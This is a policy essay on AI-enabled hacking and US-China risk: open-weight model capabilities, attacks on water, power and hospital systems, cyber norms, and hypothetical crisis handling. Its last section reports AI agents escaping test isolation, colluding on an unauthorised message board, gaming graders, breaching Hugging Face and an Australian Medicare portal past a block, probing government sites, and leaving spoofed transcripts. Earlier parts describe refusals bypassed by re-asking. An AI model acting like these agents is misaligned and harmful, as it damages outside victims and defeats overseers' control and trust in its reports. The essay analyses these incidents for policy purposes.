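The easiest way for a state to get AI hacking capabilities is to download an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on The Last Ones, a test involving a long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro did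 worse on that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best model at hacking in its own time, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks is probably more than seven months.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper, however. AISI estimated that one long run on a test network cost $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for the comparable Claude models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

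If the lag holds, open-weight models will match the September 2026 version of Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh expects this to happen in 2027, but AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the recent jumps.

Attackers may not need to wait for frontier models. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, reports that attackers in July used a system built on open-source agents to break into a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies. It also quotes Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, who advised people to worry less about frontier models than about those already on the market. An agreement limited to frontier models would do nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

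The second way is to steal a closed model's weights. A thief would get the newest model and could remove its safeguards. In 2024, researchers at RAND counted 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the data centre. The thief would still need a lot of expensive hardware to run the model at scale, which makes this route more useful to China or Russia than to a criminal gang.

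Copying a model's outputs is slower but needs no break-in. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA said in September 2026 that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had done this to American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Bessent had already threatened sanctions in July, according to Güldoğan's *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (2026).

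Distillation is a normal technique, but a company that hides its identity to get round another's terms of use is doing more than normal research. DeepSeek and Z.ai also made the two models that AISI tested. Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how far their progress depended on American models' outputs. Better policing of accounts might widen the lag if they relied on those outputs heavily, but would change little otherwise.

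### What the nationality of a model proves

The US government also says that attackers have used Chinese models. On 12 November 2026 Bessent said that Iranians had used one to disable refrigerators in French supermarkets. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard for the attacks, which affected about 700 shops and the public blood bank, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. Iran rejected the French accusation.

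Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* correctly objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. He hadn't named the model either. China's foreign ministry had already responded on 8 October to a general question about Chinese AI in cyberattacks. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that China opposes both hacking and spreading disinformation for political ends (Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ*).

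The FBI has better evidence for the broader charge. It examined copies of ARTEX under attackers' control and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It attributed this to their ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as a security test. Attackers used American models as well. GTG-1002 used Claude, and so did the Chinese-speaking attacker who took data on about 67,000 people from South Korean banks.

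The use of a Chinese model in an attack is almost no evidence of who attacked, because anyone can download DeepSeek, including people in the United States. The evidence supports a complaint about how Chinese developers release their models, which is a reasonable subject for negotiations, but it does not support an accusation that Beijing took part. China may share the concern, since its Ministry of State Security published its own warning about the French attacks on 28 October, two weeks before Bessent spoke.

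### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

British government pilot projects have used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in official systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, and the AI Security Institute found real faults in its own cloud systems.

Defenders' one lasting advantage is that they can see their own code. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than an earlier Claude model, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). Developers can also search a program for flaws before releasing it, when attackers have no copy to study. If enough developers did this, attackers would eventually have far fewer flaws to find.

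But defenders still have to repair each flaw, which is slow. If, for example, they need 60 days to install a repair after a flaw becomes known, and attackers need 40 days to learn to exploit it, the system is exposed for 20 days. If AI then cuts repair to 30 days and exploitation to one, the system is exposed for 29 days, so defenders are worse off even though they work twice as fast. The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours. That would close the gap, but it is unrealistic for a hospital that can't restart its equipment at will.

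Some owners don't fix even the flaws they know about, and a tool that finds more flaws won't help a utility that has nobody to fix them. Inglis said that recent attacks on small American water systems exploited weaknesses that had been public for years, and there is no evidence that the attackers used AI.

Defenders also depend on getting the best models first. Anthropic gave large technology companies early access to Mythos Preview for this reason, and they have perhaps half a year before open-weight models catch up. America's allies can't take such access for granted. In September 2026 Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with British testers until American tests were finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. Britain has since kept its access.

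AI probably favours attackers for the next year or two, because they can use a new model immediately while defenders have to change millions of old systems. Well-staffed organisations may already be better off with AI than without it, but every large country also has many poorly staffed ones. A government can therefore feel exposed to its rival and still see good opportunities to attack it.

### What a promise about hacking achieved in 2015

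The United States and China have tried before to limit hacking by agreement. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets and other business information to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to regular high-level talks on cybercrime and a hotline for urgent problems. Two months later the G20 endorsed the same rule on commercial theft.

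The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. A Chinese agency could still copy the design of an American fighter for China's air force, but it was not supposed to pass an airliner's design to a Chinese manufacturer. The United States gave up little, since it said it had never stolen secrets to help its companies.

The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that the breaches it attributed to groups in China had fallen by about 90% in two years, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of commercial theft on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

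Some analysts credit American pressure, noting that US prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014 and that Washington was threatening sanctions just before Xi's visit. They argue that the promise worked while Beijing feared punishment and failed as relations worsened. Others give more weight to Xi's reorganisation of the army, which he had his own reasons to carry out and which disrupted the units that did much of the hacking.

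A third view is that some of the theft continued undetected. Security companies can count only the intrusions they detect. As the hacking shifted from army units to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were generally more careful, the count would have fallen even if the amount stolen had not. Nobody has a measure of undetected theft that could test this view.

The 2015 US-China agreement against cyber theft for commercial gain would be hard to apply to a stolen AI model, because one copy could serve both a company and an army. If Chinese government hackers copied an American model's weights to help a Chinese company, they would break the agreement, but copying the same weights for the Chinese army would be ordinary espionage.

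## Could an AI-assisted attack shut down power, water or hospitals?

The 2015 promise concerned stolen information, but an intruder can also stop a power plant or flood a pumping station, and attackers did both in 2026. These attacks disrupted single sites or a few towns, usually for hours or days. Cutting off a whole country's power for weeks would be far harder, and no cyberattack has done it. AI seems to make the smaller attacks easier, mainly because it can explain equipment that few hackers used to understand.

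### From the office network to the pump

An *industrial control system* runs equipment in a continuous loop. In a waterworks, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a small computer called a controller compares the reading with a set level and starts or stops the pump. Staff watch on a screen and can change the settings. Billing and email run on a separate office network. Many utilities have linked that network to the control system, often so that a contractor can fix problems without driving to the site.

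An intruder in the office network can steal customers' records but still has to get past several obstacles to damage a pump.

| Obstacle | Why it stops attackers | Does AI lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the control system | A well-run plant restricts the links between its office and its equipment | Somewhat: agents find forgotten links faster, but they can't use a link that doesn't exist |
| Understanding the equipment | The effect of a setting depends on what the controller operates, and every plant is different | Considerably: a model can explain manuals and unfamiliar devices |
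| Safety devices | They stop the process when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous | Hardly at all for a mechanical relief valve, more for a device that runs on software |
| Manual operation | Staff can close a valve or a breaker on site | Only indirectly: attacks on many sites at once could leave too few staff for each |

In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, in the first blackout that hackers are known to have caused. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. In 2017, hackers linked to Russia got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Their program unexpectedly shut the plant down, which may have prevented a major accident, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, Adevărul's summary of a Financial Times analysis.

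Attackers' lack of knowledge about industrial machinery has probably protected more plants than good security has. The security company Kaspersky listed roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), those few differed mainly in whether the attacker understood the machinery. One attacker who understood it destroyed the refrigeration compressors of an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall, another security company, counted just 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025.

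Hospitals are easier to disrupt because an attacker needn't touch any machinery. Ordinary ransomware is enough, since doctors who can't open patient records or test results have to postpone operations. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals, and nobody has suggested that they needed AI to do it. One of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

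### Can models plan and carry out such an attack?

In October 2026, Frenos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, published a study of attack planning by ten unnamed AI models. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which were attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts.

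The researchers told each of the ten models about the target, the access it already had, the actions available and the goal, then checked in a simulator whether its plan would reach that goal, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. Six of the ten were frontier models, and the three weakest of these succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best non-American open-weight model, which anyone can download, did better than those three, succeeding in 36.2% of attempts. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%.

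A success rate of 36.2% may be good enough for planning, because an attacker can ask again. If the attempts were independent, five of them would produce at least one workable plan about 89% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.362)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.89

The real figure is probably lower, since a model that makes a mistake about a plant once is likely to repeat it. The attacker would also have to identify the good plan without Frenos's simulator, and trying a bad one on real equipment could alert staff.

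Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results, though it was open about the study's limits. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. The researchers didn't attack a live plant, and the study doesn't show that a model could choose a target and carry out an attack without human direction.

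The British AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no commercial interest in the results, tested whether models could carry out an attack on Cooling Tower, its simulated industrial network. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network was undefended, and AISI gave the model its initial access. The harder Zero Energy test, which OpenAI's models passed in December, involved an office network with no industrial equipment.

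Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that also sells cybersecurity, tested frontier models on a laboratory mock-up of a factory with real controllers and motors. The models achieved all eight of its attack goals, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). One run went from the edge of the network to the control system in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it, after pausing for a person's permission as the rules required. Ordinary protections slowed the models but did not stop them, although a setting on the equipment blocked one attempt to start a motor. The models mostly relied on weaknesses that a skilled engineer could have used, including default passwords.

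Two smaller experiments bear on how much expertise an attacker still needs. Researchers at the Israeli company Claroty used AI to reproduce about six months of research on industrial refrigeration in 28 minutes, according to the news site ynet. They already knew what a correct answer looked like, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably take longer. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack to another model of controller and accidentally destroyed the controller. Claude still needed significant human guidance, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). A spy who only wanted to look around a foreign power plant could destroy equipment by accident in the same way.

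### What happened in 2026

| Target | What happened | Who is suspected | Public evidence that attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A water utility near Monterrey, Mexico, December 2025 to February 2026 | The attackers failed to enter the control system | Unknown | Strong: investigators recovered their AI-written tools |
| Water systems in at least seven US states | Lost pressure and flooding | Iran is a leading suspect | Partial: hackers used an AI-written script against a device involved in the attacks |
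| A British power plant | It shut down for four days, without affecting the wider supply | Iran-backed hackers, according to The Telegraph | None |
| About 700 French shops, 12 October | Spoiled food and fires | France blames Iran, which denies it | Weak: an Israeli expert's estimate, and Bessent's claim that the attackers used a Chinese model |
| Shops in at least nine European countries, early November | Another wave of attacks on refrigeration | Belgium cites signs of a possible Iranian link | None |

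AI's role is best documented in the attack that did no physical damage. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped investigate the intrusion near Monterrey and examined 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written, according to its *AI in the Breach*. Claude did most of the technical work and OpenAI's models analysed the data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. The attackers seemed to have no experience with industrial equipment, but Claude helped them recognise it and read the manufacturer's documents. They then tried to log in to the control system and failed.

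In the United States, some towns advised residents to boil water as a precaution. The evidence that AI contributed comes from an official warning in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a common industrial device. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that this device had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. But the warning does not establish what the script did, and by mid-October nobody had publicly attributed any particular water failure to AI.

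A cyberattack on French supermarkets heated refrigerators to 50°C for about six hours and cost one chain tens of millions of euros in a day, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές* cites a count of at least 15 fires. French investigators traced the attack to a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard because the attackers used Farsi and internet addresses in Iran. Prosecutors called these signs characteristic of the unit, according to Cotidianul's *Franța acuză Iranul pentru atacul asupra frigiderelor din supermarketurile franceze*, though other attackers could fake both. An Israeli expert thinks AI helped the attackers quickly learn how to disrupt industrial refrigeration, according to ynet, but this is only an estimate. In early November somebody also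 tried to overheat French blood stores, but the attempt failed before it could damage any blood products.

On 2 December Axios reported that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard, was building AI models into its attack systems. HeadTopics' *نقش هوش مصنوعی در حملات سایبری ایران به زیرساختهای جهانی* reports that the security company Recorded Future had watched the group for about nine months and found signs that it was moving to systematic use of several models. Some researchers also saw possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude. None of this proves that AI carried out any of the European attacks.

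Iranian groups could do much of this before capable models existed. According to Jacobs in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure*, CyberAv3ngers interfered with at least 75 industrial devices in 2023. Recorded Future (2026) concluded in July that AI had very likely sped up Iran's existing capabilities rather than created new ones. That fits the evidence better than the idea that AI caused the attacks. But faster tools would most help groups like these, which already want to disrupt a country's water supply and have practised.

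### A defence that few utilities pay for

Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, thinks the danger is less than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. He told the Financial Times that these systems can be defended. He thought defenders could win but did not think they would. Adevărul reports that he expects cyberattacks on industrial equipment to kill people.

Some made-up numbers show why Lee can be right that defence is possible. Suppose hackers attack 1,000 small water utilities. They can reach the control system at 20% of them, understand the equipment at 10% of those, and get past the safety devices and staff half the time:

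1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 10 damaged utilities

If hackers can get into 100 utilities but understand the systems at only 10% of them, they can both reach and understand 10. If AI raises that share to 80%, the number rises to 80. If nine in ten of the exposed utilities then close the connection that let the hackers in, it falls to 8. Restricting remote access can therefore cancel a large gain in the attackers' knowledge, and it requires no advanced AI.

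Many utilities haven't adopted basic protections. In spring 2026 an internet scan found more than 5,200 controllers from one manufacturer exposed online, about three-quarters of them in the United States. Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require these protections at water utilities, but it withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

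Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, worries more broadly that an accidental attack could get out of control with AI's help and break into weak systems around the world. In this scenario, the worst he considers reasonable, ambulances would turn back and shops couldn't take payments. He compares it to WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread between countries in 2017. NotPetya began as an attack on Ukraine, which Western governments blame on Russia, and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

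Closing remote connections to pumps would do little against Martin's scenario, which depends on the ordinary computers everybody uses. Such an attack has happened before, but so far AI is needed only to speed it up. Researchers at Orange Cyberdefense recorded about 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026, and none was run entirely by AI. Lee's warning about poorly protected plants therefore has stronger evidence for now. Martin's gives governments a better reason to talk to each other, because a program that spreads by itself could also infect computers in the country that released it.

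### Hidden access in peacetime

Volt Typhoon is the best-known example of *pre-positioning*, in which intruders gain access to systems so that they can disrupt them later. In February 2024 American authorities said the group, which they link to China, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, a finding CloudSEK cites. If China attacked Taiwan, the United States would need ports, railways and electricity to send forces to help. Disrupting these could delay the forces, and the prospect of blackouts at home might make a president hesitate to send them.

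Secret access is hard to use as a threat, though. It can't deter an American president who doesn't know about it, and once China revealed it, engineers would start removing it. China denies involvement with Volt Typhoon. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks at a private meeting in Geneva, which the Americans present took as an admission and a warning over Taiwan.

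China makes similar accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said the US National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time, on which communications, finance and power networks depend. Each government therefore has reason to think the other is already inside some of its civilian systems.

Discovering such access could itself cause a crisis. If American engineers found Chinese software in a Pacific port's power supply during a standoff over Taiwan, they might not know whether it had been there for years or was part of an attack due to start that night. Removing it could prompt China to use its remaining access before losing that too, but leaving it in place would risk a blackout. In a quiet year, the same discovery would lead to a diplomatic protest.

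AI could make these discoveries more frequent. A model that is good at attacking networks can also search them for intruders, and if many utilities adopted a powerful new model in the same month, they might find several old intrusions at once. Officials could easily mistake the reports for a new campaign. What intruders do with their access also matters. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says that, according to Dragos, hostile groups began in 2025 to map how particular plants control their physical processes, which is hard to explain as a search for secrets.

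### When AI runs the equipment

AI inside a power or water system could also cause a failure without an attacker. Since 2018 Google has let an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centres. The system sends instructions every five minutes, and local controls check them against safety limits before applying them. That AI is much narrower than a frontier model. A general-purpose agent in charge of a waterworks could make stranger mistakes, such as concluding from a broken sensor that a tank is empty, so independent safety limits would matter more. In December 2025 American, Australian and other cybersecurity agencies advised operators that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

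A mistake is more dangerous when many places share the same software. One company's AI might manage the charging of 500,000 electric cars, each drawing 7 kilowatts. If it wrongly started them all at once, demand would jump by 3.5 gigawatts, more than the roughly 3 gigawatts of fast reserve that the main European grid keeps for sudden imbalances. Operators have other ways to prevent a blackout, but they would have to act quickly. An attacker could cause the same jump on purpose by corrupting the AI's data.

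The accident and the attack would look alike from outside. If the AI came from a foreign supplier, a frightened government might suspect the supplier's country before engineers had read the logs. A promise by suppliers to hand over logs quickly would help settle which it was.

### Data centres as military targets

An enemy might now want to destroy the data centres that run AI, as well as other civilian sites such as power stations and ports. In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted its cloud services there. By April the Revolutionary Guard had named five major American technology companies as "legitimate targets", according to Anomali's *Iran's Cyber War Is Accelerating* (2026).

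Under the law of war, an attacker may strike an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs targeting software could meet that test. The same building may hold hospital records and process card payments, so the attacker must also weigh the harm to civilians. Armed forces that rent space in commercial data centres put the other customers at risk of attack, and an enemy usually can't see which machines do military work.

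These strikes differ from the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja propose as a way to deter rivals from developing superintelligence. An army at war may simply want to cut off a service its enemy is using. Keeping copies of essential data in another country would limit the damage, but some governments require hospitals and banks to store data at home. States could also promise to keep military work out of data centres that serve hospitals, but they would lose some cheap computing capacity, and their rivals would find the promise hard to check.

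### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In July 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its use in serving the public. The UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report, and later UN reports reaffirmed the norms.

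The norm is voluntary. No court or inspector decides whether a state has broken it, so after the refrigerator attack France turned to the European Union for sanctions. The norm also applies mainly in peacetime. During a war, the law of armed conflict governs what an army may attack, and it protects hospitals more strictly than power stations.

States have shown limited respect for the norm. The General Assembly adopted its resolution on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut off power in Ukraine. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies responsibility. In 2022 a hacking group that Israeli media linked to Israel caused a fire at an Iranian steelworks. If the French are right about October 2026, Iran clearly broke the norm in France, which had taken no part in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran could argue that the attacks on American water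 systems were part of a war, but that would not make a town's drinking water a lawful target.

Pre-positioning falls largely outside the norm, because an intruder who waits inside a power company has damaged nothing. AI widens this gap by shortening the time between getting in and being able to cause harm. The norm also covers only damage done "intentionally", and an AI-assisted tool can destroy a controller by accident, as happened at Forescout. If a spy's tool did this, the state responsible could say that it never meant to cause damage, and the victim would have no easy way to tell whether that was true.

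A stricter promise would forbid states to enter the control systems of each other's waterworks and hospitals for any purpose. Any such intrusion would then be a breach, so the victim would not have to prove intent, though it would still have to work out who had broken in. The United States and China would lose little ordinary intelligence by accepting this, since those systems contain few secrets, but they would give up whatever wartime leverage they have there.

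## What if an AI agent attacks another country without an order?

In 2026, AI agents got into outside organisations' systems several times without anyone telling them to. The best-documented cases did little lasting damage, and none involved a rival state.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, in each of which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to see what they could do, and the agents were supposed to have no internet access. They got online anyway and searched other companies' systems for solutions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

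Between 10 and 13 July the agents used leaked passwords to break into Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the agents could have changed Hugging Face's private source code. The company found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices over a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that 700 took part in the attack.

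The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently had a trivial motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on every task, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat. OpenAI says most of them already had the right answers but believed the program would also check how they got them. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

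Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An alarm at OpenAI went off only on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. It had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July, ten days after the main break-in began.

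### Medicare and the American government websites

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the portal. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent found a way around the block. It read internal program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

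Documents released in parliament show how slowly news of the breach reached the Australian government. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and attributed the last month of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Staff opened the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after OpenAI sent it, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government had not detected the intrusion itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that government investigators were also looking into why.

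OpenAI's agents also behaved oddly on American government websites. In one case over the summer, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. In another, they found developer keys for the Department of Education's data but gathered only public information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the first case on 25 September, at least several days and possibly months after it happened. It warned the agencies involved, which reported no loss of private data.

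Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. It found more rogue activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and five state governments. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) quotes Transluce as saying some of the activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". So specialists working in peacetime, with data from the open web, couldn't always tell whose agents they were looking at.

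In a smaller case, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. The company had not disclosed this, and it admitted that only after outside researchers published the story in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

### Bad tests and disobedient agents

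Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed breaches during security tests that people had set up badly. Anthropic's three cases went back to April, but the company disclosed them only at the end of July. The Ukrainian site bzh.life reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* that Google's model Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a test in May.

A badly set-up test can lead to a break-in even if the agent does exactly as instructed. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to attack a practice network but mistakenly leaves the agent able to reach a real company with a similar name, which it then attacks. The Medicare agent, by contrast, had a harmless task and broke into a server to complete it.

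The Hugging Face attack involved both kinds of failure. OpenAI's isolation was too weak for the models it was testing, but the agents also went beyond their task, and some recognised this. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning. When an agent paused over such a doubt, another posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. This doesn't mean the agents wanted to do damage, and a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

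The difference affects what a developer can credibly promise afterwards. A company that connected a test to the wrong network can show the faulty setting and correct it the same day. If an agent ignored the limits of its task, the cause is probably its training. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then rewarded some of the cheating. A developer can't remove such behaviour by changing a setting, so a foreign government has more reason to expect another attack.

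### Why a rival might not believe the truth

To the victim, a runaway agent's attack looks like one by a foreign intelligence service, because both appear as intrusions from another country's computers. The trail may not even lead to the right company. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, an unrelated cloud company, which gave them a base for later attacks. An investigator who traced traffic back to that application would have reached people who had done nothing wrong.

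Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a hospital's computer network and think there is a 20% chance that the attack was an accident. Washington then denies ordering it. Washington would also deny an attack it had ordered, so the denial should not change the officials' estimate.

Opening a company's records to foreign investigators would be more informative. Suppose Washington would do this 60% of the time after a real accident but only 5% of the time after a deliberate attack, because real records would expose the operation. If it does open them, the chance of an accident rises to 75%:

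(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.75

But if the Chinese officials think American spies could forge convincing records and would offer them 30% of the time, the chance is only 33%. These figures are made up, but they show that the evidence is weak unless it is hard to fake.

The records of the Hugging Face attack might not have satisfied a rival. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, so even an honest company may not have a reliable record of what its agents did. OpenAI also redacted parts of the investigators' report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigators' assurance that, apart from the exceptions they noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A Chinese intelligence officer probably wouldn't accept that assurance, even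 though an American reader reasonably could.

OpenAI later issued a correction, adding that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting, which seems right, but a government that already suspects a cover-up may see each new detail as something the company had tried to hide. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's own investigation. That would help more in a dispute between states if the victim's government helped choose the researchers.

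A state that had ordered an attack could also blame it on an agent. Every genuine accident makes this excuse more plausible. A spy agency could prepare the excuse by giving an agent a vague task, such as finding out about a rival's emergency services, and later claim that the agent had gone too far.

An honest claim of accident would be more believable if it came before the victim knew about the attack, because a guilty party has little reason to confess to something nobody has noticed. Australia, for example, didn't know about the Medicare breach when OpenAI reported it. An admission that comes after an accusation is much less convincing. The claim would also be more believable if the government paid compensation, made the company stop its agents and let foreigners question the engineers, because it would then give up much of what a deliberate attack might have gained.

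### A hospital outage, hour by hour

Suppose an American laboratory asks an AI agent to compare drug prices in several countries. The agent breaks into a records server shared by six hospitals in the Chinese city of Xiamen, and the server fails. It is Friday evening in China, and American warships are exercising near Taiwan, across the strait from Xiamen.

| Time | What Beijing knows | What Washington knows | A choice that raises the danger | A choice that lowers it |
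|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Doctors can't open records, perhaps because of a fault | Nothing | Beijing announces an attack | The hospitals switch to paper, and technicians copy the logs |
| Hour 4 | Somebody broke in through rented servers in Virginia | Nothing, unless Beijing asks | Beijing disables the servers, which other customers also use | Beijing asks Washington to stop the traffic and preserve the records |
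| Hour 10 | The intruder worked too fast to be a person typing | Its own agencies say they weren't involved | Washington says that no American was involved | Washington says that it ordered nothing and is still checking companies |
| Hour 24 | A patient has died after a delayed operation | The cloud company has identified the laboratory | Washington waits for lawyers before telling Beijing, or Beijing retaliates | The laboratory stops its agents, and Washington tells Beijing what it has found so far |
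| Day 3 | It has an explanation that might be false | An agent caused the outage while looking up drug prices | The laboratory withholds its logs as trade secrets | Both governments compare the logs with copies held by the cloud company |

During the first day, Beijing can prove that someone broke in and which server the intruder used last, but not whether anyone ordered it, or who. Washington can prove almost nothing at first, but by the third day it can show what the laboratory asked the agent to do. It still can't prove that no spy agency secretly asked the laboratory for help, because no document could show that.

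Washington's statement at hour 10 may matter most. American officials would be tempted to deny everything, since their own agencies have just reported no involvement. The denial would be sincere, but a day later the laboratory's records would contradict it. It would then look like a lie to Beijing, which would be less likely to believe the true explanation when it came. A narrower statement would remain true whatever the investigation found.

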